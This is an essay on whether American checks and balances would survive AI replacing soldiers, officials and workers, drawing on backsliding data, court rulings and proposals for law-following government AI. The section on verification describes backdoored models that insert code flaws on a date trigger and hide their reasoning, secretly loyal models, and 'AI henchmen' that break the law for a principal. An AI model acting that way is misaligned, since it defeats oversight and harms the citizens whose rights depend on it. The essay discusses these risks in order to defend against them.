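The danger is still greater in China than in the United States. In China the Party already controls the courts, the press and the choice of candidates, so one of the few limits left is the reluctance of the people who carry out its orders. An American president would have to get past many more obstacles. Davidson told AXRP that rulers of countries like China and Russia are already at least halfway through the process, and considered those countries at very large risk. Davidson added that American soldiers are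 currently very strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too.

Those soldiers' attitudes wouldn't automatically pass to the machines that replaced them. Davidson thinks it might be legal under current law to build military robots that simply follow the president's orders. That would be hard to reconcile with the intention of the Constitution, but its text doesn't mention robot armies.

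Someone can accept all this and still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but they can't assume that today's American checks will still exist when the AI arrives. That depends on which jobs the government automates and whom the AI systems obey. Forethought worries that tension with a rival power would push the armed forces to make these decisions in a hurry. If so, racing China to protect American institutions could help weaken them.

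Whether power in the United States stays divided also matters to people in other countries. Davidson, who lives in Britain, doubts that the United States would try to dominate the rest of the world if it did. Many American groups believe in democracy and trade. Competition among American companies would also keep down the price of AI abroad, whereas a single leader who controlled the companies could charge as much as other countries would pay.

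### Inertia, rival companies and AI for everyone

Institutions change more slowly than incentives do. Qureshi pointed out that retired and unemployed people do little paid work, yet they can vote and governments still look after their interests. Perhaps people in democracies have come to believe that everyone deserves a say, and would go on believing it after AI had taken their jobs. The military also buys new equipment slowly, which should give people time to object.

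Retired people have political rights without economic leverage, but they live in a country where most other adults work. Their votes count because working people run the elections and obey the winners. Their example doesn't show that those rights would survive if almost nobody had economic leverage. Hadshar also thinks beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Hadshar is more worried than reassured by slow military procurement, because armed forces with little practice at vetting AI might suddenly have to adopt it fast.

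Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia, but argues that incentives outweigh them in the long run. One of its examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who had bronze weapons dominated. Iron later let rulers arm many more people, and power spread out again. Drago and Laine conclude that countries can't freely choose how to organise themselves, because they have to compete with each other.

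Even if this view is right about the long run, it may not hold during the transition to transformative AI. If inertia kept American institutions working for 20 years after most people lost their economic leverage, Americans would have 20 years to decide who controls the AI systems and on what terms. The delay would help only if they made those decisions before the institutions weakened.

Competition between AI companies could also act as a check. If several have similar systems, none can easily dominate the country, and each has a reason to expose the others. Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with only one leading project, but thinks it is still serious with several.

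Rival companies do much less to restrain the government. Hadshar notes that a head of state could buy systems from many competing companies unless they all agreed to refuse, and Davidson thinks a few companies might be in a weak position to refuse the executive branch. Competition also doesn't give workers back their economic leverage. Drago and Laine expect AI to develop fairly slowly, with several strong competitors, but think the problem will arise anyway because each competitor will want to replace expensive people.

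Ordinary citizens will have AI too. Hadshar expects it to make finding out the truth much cheaper and easier, and thinks it might help large numbers of people act together, which could make the majority more powerful than ever. But governments and large companies will have more data and computing power and may keep the best models for themselves, so they might complete in minutes an investigation that takes a newspaper weeks.

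Even if everyone had equally good AI, it would help citizens most with detecting and contesting mistakes, where American institutions are already fairly strong, and least with getting the government to comply. It could find a pattern of wrongful refusals in public records and help a claimant write a lawsuit, but it couldn't make the agency obey the ruling. Davidson similarly argues that outsiders can't install their own AI on the government's military robots, and that an AI adviser with no official authority can only make recommendations.

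Finally, almost nobody, including most of the people who are powerful now, wants a few people to hold all the power. 80,000 Hours accepts that voters, the press and civil society will fight to keep their influence if they can tell what is happening, and that American institutions might be enough to stop the worst outcomes. Fear that an AI might turn on its owner could also discourage people from using it to seize power.

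Hadshar's main reply is that human institutions would probably respond in time if change continued at its usual pace, but that this pace isn't plausible. People would also struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power, especially while worrying about war or unemployment. Some of the rich and influential might not resist at all, because anyone who owned capital could become enormously richer.

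Workers might even gain power before they lose it. If AI takes over office work first, people who can do manual jobs may become scarcer and better paid until robots can do those jobs too. Hadshar is optimistic about this because people could use the extra leverage to strengthen their institutions. But they would have to do so while their wages were rising, when the danger would be easy to ignore.

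## The view that the checks are already weakening for political reasons

AI hasn't yet replaced America's soldiers, officials or voters. If the checks depended only on the government's need for these people, they should still work about as well as they did ten years ago. Many political scientists and lawyers think the checks work much worse now, because of democratic backsliding. President Trump, whose second term began in January 2025, has removed many of the officials who could object to his decisions, and Congress has done little to stop him. If these critics are right, people who expect American institutions to correct mistakes with AI are relying on checks that have already weakened.

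### How far the ratings have fallen

The steepest fall is in data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden. V-Dem asks scholars and other country experts hundreds of questions, such as whether the legislature would investigate a government that broke the law, and uses a statistical model to turn the answers into scores. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, freedom of expression, civil liberties and checks on the executive.

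V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a democracy score of 0.79 for 2023, 0.75 for 2024 and 0.57 for 2025. From 2024 to 2025 the country fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Hungary took more than four years under Viktor Orbán to fall as far. The score for legislative checks fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while the score for judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem rates elections only in the years when a country holds them, so the 2025 figure relies on the 2024 election and doesn't reflect any later changes to American elections.

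Freedom House, a Washington organisation that promotes democracy, asks outside analysts to score each country and then reaches a consensus with them and its expert advisers. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84 a year earlier. The score was 93 in 2005, according to Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which lists government accountability and media freedom as areas of "serious concern", its worst rating. No other country that Freedom House rates Free lost more points in 2025. But the United States is still rated Free, with the same score as South Africa, as eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* points out.

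Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks several hundred colleagues to rate the country's democracy from 0 to 100. The average was 67 just after the 2024 election and hit a low of 53 in April 2025. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average recovered to 60 in July 2026, about where the experts put Mexico and far below Canada's 88. Of the 568 experts, 55% said the country had fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, and 41% said it had unfair elections and weak checks. Only 3% thought the checks were strong.

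The scales differ, so the changes are easier to compare as shares of each full scale. Pew Research Center (2026) also reports a measure from the Economist Intelligence Unit.

| Measure | Before the second term | Latest score | Fall, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (Nord and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.57 (2025) | 18% |
| Bright Line Watch experts | 67 | 60 (July 2026) | 7% |
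| Freedom House | 84 | 81 (2025) | 3% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (Pew Research Center) | 7.85 | 7.65 (2025) | 2% |

The disagreement about size presumably arises partly because the measures cover different things. V-Dem's index gives heavy weight to checks on the executive, where most of the damage has been. For assessing self-correction, the scores for particular checks are more useful than the overall ratings.

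### What expert ratings can show

These measures depend heavily on judgment, and people's standards can change. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng compared expert ratings of countries worldwide with more objective facts. They reasoned that if leaders were dismantling democracy in many countries, ruling parties should be losing elections less often. But ruling parties had lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders weren't evading term limits more often either. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed for their work. Little and Meng suspected that years of alarming news coverage had made the experts harsher. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, a separate test, also found at most a modest global decline.

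*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers, replies that a count of lost elections can miss backsliding, because elected leaders who want more power now tend to weaken the courts, the press and civil society gradually. V-Dem's experts also answer narrow questions with defined answers, and its statistical model gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. The researchers tested whether the experts had grown more pessimistic and found no evidence of it, but they conceded that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, the model probably couldn't correct for it.

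That could have happened in the United States. V-Dem typically has only five to ten experts for each question, most of them with doctorates. American academics had personal reasons to be angry in 2025, when the administration was using federal money to pressure universities. But general gloom about democracy can't explain the American score, because the world average barely moved that year. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators accuse the annual report of "inflated language", but they still describe the American drop as the largest in a single year in the country's history. It is therefore fairly certain that the US declined, but much less certain by exactly how much.

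Little and Meng's own test gives a more encouraging result. Americans have voted the president's party out of the White House at each of the last three presidential elections, which is what Popper wanted voters to be able to do. But those elections don't show how well anyone can restrain a president between elections. The events of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of that, and most of them can be assessed without expert ratings.

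### Congress and the officials who could object

Madison counted on members of Congress to defend their own powers. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, and most apparently cared more about their party's president than about Congress. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, according to Nord and colleagues. The administration also cancelled or redirected money that Congress had told it to spend. V-Dem's score for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 out of 4 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025.

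Part of this weakening is ordinary partisanship, which voters can counter by giving the other party control of a chamber. Before the November 2026 midterms, Bright Line Watch (2026) expected large Democratic gains to make Congress resist Trump more forcefully. Madison's mechanism may therefore still work when different parties hold the presidency and Congress, but it gives little protection when one party holds both.

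Inspectors general look for waste and lawbreaking inside federal agencies. On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, Trump dismissed the inspectors general of about 17 agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. If an agency's AI system were wrongly refusing disability claims, its inspector general would be one of the few people inside the government with the authority to demand the test results.

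Congress also created commissions whose members a president couldn't dismiss merely for disagreeing. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as the ABA Journal noted. Two lower courts sided with Slaughter, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6 to 3. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held that the restriction was unconstitutional and explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

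The FTC protects consumers and enforces competition law, so it would be a natural place to complain about a harmful AI product. Its commissioners now know the president could fire them for investigating a company he likes. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains that the same is true at other agencies, including those that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe toys.

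Conservatives see the ruling as a return to the Constitution. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stresses that it gives any president, not just Trump, the power to remove people who exercise executive authority. There is also a democratic argument for the ruling, along Popper's lines: voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner, so if every agency answers to the president, they know whom to blame for a bad AI policy. But fewer people inside the government can then object to the policy before the next election.

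The Court did set a limit the same day, when it refused to let Trump fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Trump had accused Cook of making false statements on mortgage agreements. Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, cited the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of bodies that needn't have executive power. An independent commission to regulate AI would look much more like the FTC than either of these, so Congress would probably struggle to protect the commissioners from being fired.

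### What happens when the government loses in court

Judges have often ruled against the Trump administration, but the Supreme Court has narrowed what they can order. In *Trump v. CASA*, on 27 June 2025, it held 6 to 3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who haven't sued. The case concerned Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Presidents of both parties had complained that these injunctions let any one of several hundred judges halt a national policy.

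Judges can still protect everyone affected if the plaintiffs sue as a class. Less than two weeks after the Court's ruling, a judge in New Hampshire used a class action to block the citizenship order nationwide. But a class action takes more work and gives the government more to dispute. A disability claimant who sued alone and successfully challenged a faulty AI system might now win only their own case, while the agency kept refusing other people. The Court left open whether judges can strike down an agency's rules for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the ruling may have little effect on cases like this.

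Whether the administration obeys court rulings is the more serious question. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 337 lawsuits against the administration and found that judges had ruled against it in 165. In 57 of those, about a third, someone had accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. Accusations aren't proof, but a third is a lot when obeying a judge ought to be routine. The Supreme Court also granted most of the administration's emergency requests that year, so many of its defeats in lower courts didn't last.

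The government can be slow to obey the courts even when it admits a mistake. In March 2025 it deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who lived in Maryland, to a prison in El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to that country. Government lawyers called this an error. On 10 April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release, but officials insisted for weeks that they couldn't bring him back. He returned on 6 June to face criminal charges.

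The best evidence that the courts still check the president is the ruling on Trump's tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that the emergency powers law he had relied on doesn't authorise any tariffs. Two of the justices he had appointed joined the majority. The tariffs were central to his economic policy, so the Court ruled against him on something he cared about.

Trump called the ruling "terrible", insulted the justices and imposed a new 10% tariff on imports from around the world under a different law. Nord and colleagues consider this a way of circumventing the Court. But the government also obeyed the ruling by no longer using the emergency law, and the new one caps tariffs at 15% and lets them last only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The correction came about a year after the first emergency tariffs, and importers had paid well over $100 billion by then.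 The government can refund money, so a year's delay did less permanent harm than it would have if officials had given an AI system control of weapons or police.

Judges can't help people who are too frightened to sue. In 2025 Trump issued orders punishing law firms that had represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and four federal judges ruled for them, though the Justice Department appealed. Nine other large firms instead made deals with Trump, promising nearly $1 billion of free legal work for causes he supported. The firms best able to afford a long case over the government's use of AI may also have the most government-related business to lose.

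Dartmouth's *Legal Experts Say Rule of Law Has Hit a 10-Year Low* (2026) reports that federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the rule of law was in its worst state for at least a decade. The tariff ruling came out on the survey's second day, so most respondents presumably knew about it.

### Pressure on news organisations

V-Dem's score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, the lowest since the Second World War. In February 2025 the White House took control of which reporters cover the president at close quarters. Trump sued The Wall Street Journal in July over a story about his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and also sued The New York Times. In the autumn the Defense Department told reporters to publish only information it had authorised.

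Nearly all the major news organisations handed in their Pentagon passes rather than agree to the department's terms, and they kept publishing stories it disliked. Newspapers have strong reasons to fight, but a company that owns a news organisation among many other businesses may not. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over the editing of an interview while waiting for federal regulators to approve a merger.

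American reporters remain far freer than Chinese ones, and they are the source of most of what critics know about the administration. But an engineer who wanted to expose a dangerous military AI system would, like Edward Snowden, need a newspaper willing to publish secret documents. The engineer could no longer count on every large news company to take that risk.

### Damage that voters could repair

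Countries often recover from backsliding. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of the episodes in the current worldwide wave have been reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. In Poland, a broad coalition won the 2023 election and began to restore freedom of expression and undo its predecessor's control of state institutions. Poland's score was still lower in 2025 than in 2015, because some of the previous government's changes have been hard to undo.

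American experts also think a lot depends on the next presidential election. In the July survey, Bright Line Watch asked them to predict the country's rating in 2032. Their average prediction was 72 if a Democrat wins in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. The first figure is higher than the rating before Trump's second term, so even these experts, who have tended to be too pessimistic, think voters could repair all of the damage.

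That may be a little optimistic, since only the Court or a constitutional amendment, not voters, could overturn *Trump v. Slaughter*. Restoring the old checks would require a president who wanted less power, and the next one might be glad to inherit the power to fire commissioners.

Backsliding damages the checks but leaves the means of repairing them. According to Nord and colleagues, countries recover through fair elections, courts and legislatures that resist, a united opposition, independent media and sustained protest. People who fear that AI will make human cooperation unnecessary worry that these means could stop working. About 7 million Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump on 18 October 2025, and any government that depends on people's work has to take a crowd of that size seriously. A government with automated agencies and a robot army might be able to ignore both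 the crowd and the next election result.

Someone who worries only about backsliding can still support an American lead if they expect the checks to recover before transformative AI arrives. If the AI arrives first, a president with an obedient Congress and the power to fire most agency heads could decide whose orders the government's AI systems follow. More than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025, which gives agencies a practical reason to automate and leaves fewer people who might refuse an illegal order.

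## The view that checks can be built into AI systems and the rules for using them

If agencies replace departing employees with AI, somebody has to decide which orders the AI will refuse. Some people see this as an opportunity, though they agree that the old checks won't carry over on their own. Engineers choose how a robot soldier behaves, and Congress can set the terms on which the army uses it. Together they might replace the check that people provided by being able to refuse orders.

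*Liberty by Design* argues that if the United States automates its military and executive branch without also upgrading its checks and balances, Americans may never be free again. It recommends doing both at once, because it also argues that the country must not fall behind China. It says the new system should be robust enough for democracy to survive even if Americans elect a would-be tyrant.

### Orders that a law-following AI would refuse

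*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed proposal. It concerns AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person or body that gives it instructions, but won't break the law for them. The paper calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it will break the law whenever this helps its principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman may still obey most laws, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit.

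The difference matters most in government, where the fear of punishment restrains human officials. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save their eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note to withhold it as punishment for disrespect. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay. But that law covers only "persons", so if an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue.

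They don't expect an AI to obey every law. The core of constitutional and criminal law matters far more than the rules on jaywalking, and an agent might sometimes run a small legal risk, as people do. Programmers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because AI models can read them. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time, though models often failed to recall the rules. Performance has improved a lot since then, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that a later OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams.

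When O'Keefe first proposed the idea on a forum, in *Law-Following AI 1*, a commenter objected that an AI that did what people wanted would follow the good laws anyway. Whether it would depends on whose wishes it followed, because an AI that did exactly what a president wanted would follow only the laws the president liked.

### Whose reading of the law it would use

Some orders are so clearly illegal that any law-following AI agent should refuse them, however it interprets the law. In one scenario in *Law-Following AI*, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

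Trump's emergency tariffs would have been a much harder case for AI agents collecting customs duties. In April 2025 he taxed imports from most of the world under a law that lets presidents "regulate" imports in an emergency but doesn't mention tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so agents required to follow the law would have had to ask whether it authorized his order. They would have found no clear answer in the statute or earlier cases. Judges disagreed too, and an appeals court split 7 to 4 against the tariffs before the Supreme Court ruled.

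What the agents did next would have depended on whose reading of the law their designers had told them to use.

If the AI systems had relied on their own judgment, they might have refused at once. A company's software would then have stopped the president's main economic policy before any court had considered it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that agents acting on unorthodox legal conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order.

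They find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent couldn't count on bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, because none of these affects whether an action is legal. But in April 2025 the prediction would have been very uncertain, so the designers would also have had to choose a threshold. An agent that refuses any order with at least a 30% chance of being illegal would refuse far more often than one that refuses only when it is 90% sure. Many rules that bind the executive branch are also never tested in court, so the agent would have little to predict.

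If the agents had followed the president's reading of the law, they would have collected the tariffs. A president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require AI that sometimes rejects those interpretations. If it couldn't, a president might get the AI to follow almost any order by finding a lawyer to approve it.

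For tariffs, an AI could reasonably compromise by collecting the money, recording who paid, consulting human lawyers and stopping when the Supreme Court ruled. Human customs officers did much the same. But an AI should need much less certainty to refuse an order whose effects can't be undone, such as firing on a crowd.

Law-following AI would help most where the law is clear and officials overlook or ignore it. An agent that checked Kilmar Abrego Garcia's file would have refused to put him on the plane to El Salvador. Once an agency had lost one disability case, an AI that predicted court decisions would stop denying similar claims, even from people who hadn't sued.

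This would also make individual judges more powerful. If one district judge could change how every government AI interpreted a law, people would put more pressure on judges, and one judge's eccentric views could affect the whole country. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Another problem, according to the workshop proceedings, is that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Designers would have to decide how strictly the AI should obey a law, and whether it should follow the law's literal words or its purpose.

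### Who would check that the AI obeys

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to pass a test before they take on sensitive government work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) calls this verification essential. Punishing the government afterwards works badly because officials and agencies are so well protected from lawsuits.

But a model can behave well in a test and badly later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors found a goal that researchers had planted in a model only when they had its training data and its weights, the numbers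 that determine how it behaves, while a team that could only ask the model questions failed to find it.

A tester therefore needs deep access to a company's work, and the foundation argues that it matters who gets this access. Every American body now able to evaluate the leading models belongs to the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for secret loyalty to a company or to China, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also buys AI, licenses chip exports and enforces competition law, so companies might shape their models to please it without being asked. The foundation wants Congress to give the job of testing to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies on Congress's behalf, or to a similar body.

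The Constitution makes it hard to set up a body that is independent of the president and can also enforce the results of its AI tests. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the heads of any new executive agency that tested AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected, because only Congress can remove its head. But for that reason the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that its head can't exercise executive power. The GAO could probably test a system and publish the results, but not forbid an agency to use it. Congress would have to enforce the results by refusing to pay for systems that failed, and the president would have to respect that decision.

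Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards. But it thinks many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent most attempts. Removing one would also take effort and might alert everyone else. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even most people with power have an interest in keeping the safeguards.

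### Published rules and several suppliers

In addition to obedience to the law, Forethought recommends that AI companies publish the documents that describe how their models should behave (often called model specs or constitutions), with secret parts removed for military systems. Outsiders could then see whom a system is supposed to obey. Forethought also recommends that companies let independent groups try to make the models break the rules, and that they record a digital fingerprint of each model just after training so that anyone could detect later tampering.

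No official should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders might have to pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials. Government AI also shouldn't serve the interests of a political party.

Forethought also thinks armed forces should buy AI from several independent suppliers, in case one supplier's systems have a secret loyalty. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 10% chance of selling a compromised system. If the armed forces buy everything from one supplier, there's a 10% chance that all their AI is compromised. If they buy from all three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one system is compromised rises to about 27%. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Using several suppliers is therefore good protection only if a single compromised system isn't powerful enough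 to do much harm and the other systems can stop it.

The suppliers' faults may not be independent either. A compromised model could pass on its loyalty to the systems it helps to build, so Forethought also wants developers of military AI to use models from several companies. Different companies' models might misread a law the same way if they were trained on similar texts. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that offices in every branch of government already use the same few models.

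Many people will also object to letting private companies decide what an elected government's AI may do. In 2024 Google's image generator produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 because of how Google had tried to make its pictures more varied. O'Keefe and colleagues use this example to argue for training AI to follow the law rather than a company's values. Elected legislators make the law, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Training AI to follow the law reduces the problem, but the company's staff would still train the model and decide how it treats unclear cases.

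Companies aren't well placed to supervise the government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how officials use their models. A supplier that insists on limits can also lose the work. After Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of its models by the Pentagon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using them, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours, according to Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*. Having several suppliers therefore makes it easier to replace a company that objects.

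### When the abuse is legal

An AI that obeys the law will also carry out harmful orders if they are legal. It should have refused to help fire Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC in 2025, but after the Supreme Court ruled in her case, it would have helped fire her successors.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) explains that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI's speed and scale. For example, American agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts can't do much with millions of people's records, but an AI could combine those records into a list of everyone who seems to oppose the government. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for an AI.

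Forethought acknowledges that some dangerous steps, including training a model to be secretly loyal to someone, may be legal, and wants separate bans on them. It also suggests a minimal rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, but admits that this would be hard to assess. However, the further such rules go beyond the law, the more power they give to whoever writes them.

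Congress could update the laws instead, and Forethought proposes closing the gap that lets agencies buy data. But a president whose party controls Congress could also change the law in the opposite direction, as Orbán did in Hungary. Law-following AI would therefore protect the United States much better against a coup than against legal backsliding. It would at least force a president to act through votes and court cases, which take time and are usually visible to the public.

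### AI for Congress and the courts

If the executive branch alone uses advanced AI, it might gain a large advantage over the bodies meant to oversee it. In her interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar was enthusiastic about giving several branches of government the best systems. Forethought suggests training judges and members of Congress to use AI, sending them technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress closed it in 1995.

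They would also need evidence to examine. Forethought wants agencies to log everything their AI does and keep the logs as federal records. Software could flag suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee, and the GAO could audit AI in national security work. AI is in some ways easier to audit than people, because it writes out much of its reasoning and leaves records automatically, though the 2024 experiment is a reason not to rely on the reasoning alone.

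*AGI and the division of powers within government* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises questions about sharing a powerful AI within government. If every member of the House could consult it, incumbents would gain an advantage over challengers, and some members might leak what they learned. A president might call the AI a weapon and deny it to others, including the other party's presidential candidate.

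The executive branch already gets early access to new AI models. Forethought reports that a 2026 executive order gives parts of the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A month's advantage may not matter much now, but it could if AI improved much faster. Even with the same access, Congress would not become as powerful as the executive branch. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as a technology that increases the power of whoever uses it, and the executive branch has far more staff and secret data to use it with than Congress has.

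In an online discussion of Forethought's report on coups, one participant warned that some protections against coups might raise the risk of AI itself taking over. More audits for hidden goals would reduce both risks. But giving a dangerous model to more organisations might make a coup harder while creating more chances for someone to steal the model or lose control of it.

### Keeping people's economic leverage

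None of these measures would give workers back the leverage they lose when AI does their jobs. The Intelligence Curse argues that institutional solutions won't be stable without that leverage, because people may lose their influence while they are still trying to build the institutions.

Drago and Laine propose a three-part programme. People should first *avert* disasters by making the world more resistant to dangerous uses of AI, which is good in itself and weakens the argument for putting all AI under central control. They should also *diffuse* AI, first by building tools that make people more productive and later by giving everyone AI that serves them personally. Finally, they should *democratise* institutions so that they stay tied to people's needs as economic incentives change.

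Their own account of how companies will adopt AI shows how hard the second part would be. They imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Companies first stop hiring juniors, then lay off more senior people as the AI improves. Eventually human involvement slows the AI down and makes the results worse, so a company that chose tools that help its staff rather than replace them would lose to its competitors.

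Drago and Laine think people might remain better than AI at long-term planning and judgments of taste for years, and that new technology or policy could change the outcome. Tools that help people could therefore delay the loss of most people's leverage, especially if governments taxed automation or subsidised the alternatives. The tools probably wouldn't prevent that loss once AI could do nearly all work better than people.

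Another approach is to share the profits through a public fund that owns part of the AI companies and pays each citizen a dividend, as Alaska's oil fund has done since 1982. But people would then depend on the government to keep paying, and they could not strike if it cut the dividend, as workers can when their pay is cut. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

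Public ownership could also concentrate power, because a president who controlled the fund's shares would have another way to influence the companies that supply the government's AI. If citizens owned the shares directly, they could vote them, though millions of small shareholders rarely act together. They would also depend on courts to stop the government from taking the shares. So public ownership could strengthen working institutions but couldn't easily substitute for them.

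### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

AI companies had gone further than legislators. OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution required Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asked. It compared Claude to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts. But the document covered only Anthropic's general-access models, and a company can rewrite its own rules.

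In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, and in August that year the federal government's purchasing agency made deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But a department that has signed with several suppliers may still rely on only one for a critical system.

Federal rules covered much less. An executive order required government AI to be truthful and ideologically neutral, but Forethought still listed law-following AI as a proposal that needed work. A Defense Department directive governed autonomous weapons, but the department could rescind it at any time. No specific rules governed general-purpose AI in the military. Congressional offices mostly used the same commercial products as the public, and nobody outside the executive branch was checking government models for secret loyalties.

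The measures closest to shared ownership had little to do with AI. A 2025 law put $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The executive branch also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but citizens received no dividend or vote from it.

Forethought still thinks rules for government AI are achievable, because Congress has to pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year and can add provisions to them.

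## How quickly the United States has corrected grave mistakes, and for whom

Congress passes military bills every year, but Americans have often taken much longer than that to undo a grave mistake. In four famous cases, the government wronged people inside the United States until somebody eventually made it stop, and the delay varied widely.

| Case | Error begins | Exposure | Official reversal | Remedy |
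|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedition Act | July 1798 | Public from the start | Act expires, March 1801 | Pardons, 1801; Congress starts repaying fines, 1840 |
| Incarceration of Japanese Americans | February 1942 | Camps public from the start; hidden evidence emerges in the early 1980s | Army lifts its ban on living on the West Coast, January 1945 | Redress law, August 1988; first payments, October 1990 |
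| Tuskegee syphilis study | 1932 | July 1972 | Study ends, November 1972 | $10 million settlement, 1974; presidential apology, 1997 |
| Watergate | June 1972 | News reports from June 1972; White House tapes revealed, July 1973 | President Nixon resigns, August 1974 | Campaign finance law, 1974; ethics and inspector general laws, 1978 |

In three of the four cases, the government stopped within three years. Some victims waited decades longer for a remedy, and many died before receiving one.

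### Who failed first and who acted

The Sedition Act made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" criticism of Congress or the president, and prosecutors used it against opposition newspaper editors. The courts didn't stop them, and Supreme Court justices, who also travelled the country as trial judges, presided over several of the trials. Voters were a better check than the courts. Vermonters re-elected a congressman, Matthew Lyon, while he was in jail for breaking the Act, though Congress didn't repay his fine until about 18 years after his death. In 1800 the country replaced President Adams with Thomas Jefferson. It also helped that the Act had an expiry date, as section 215 of the Patriot Act did in 2015, so it could end without a vote to repeal it.

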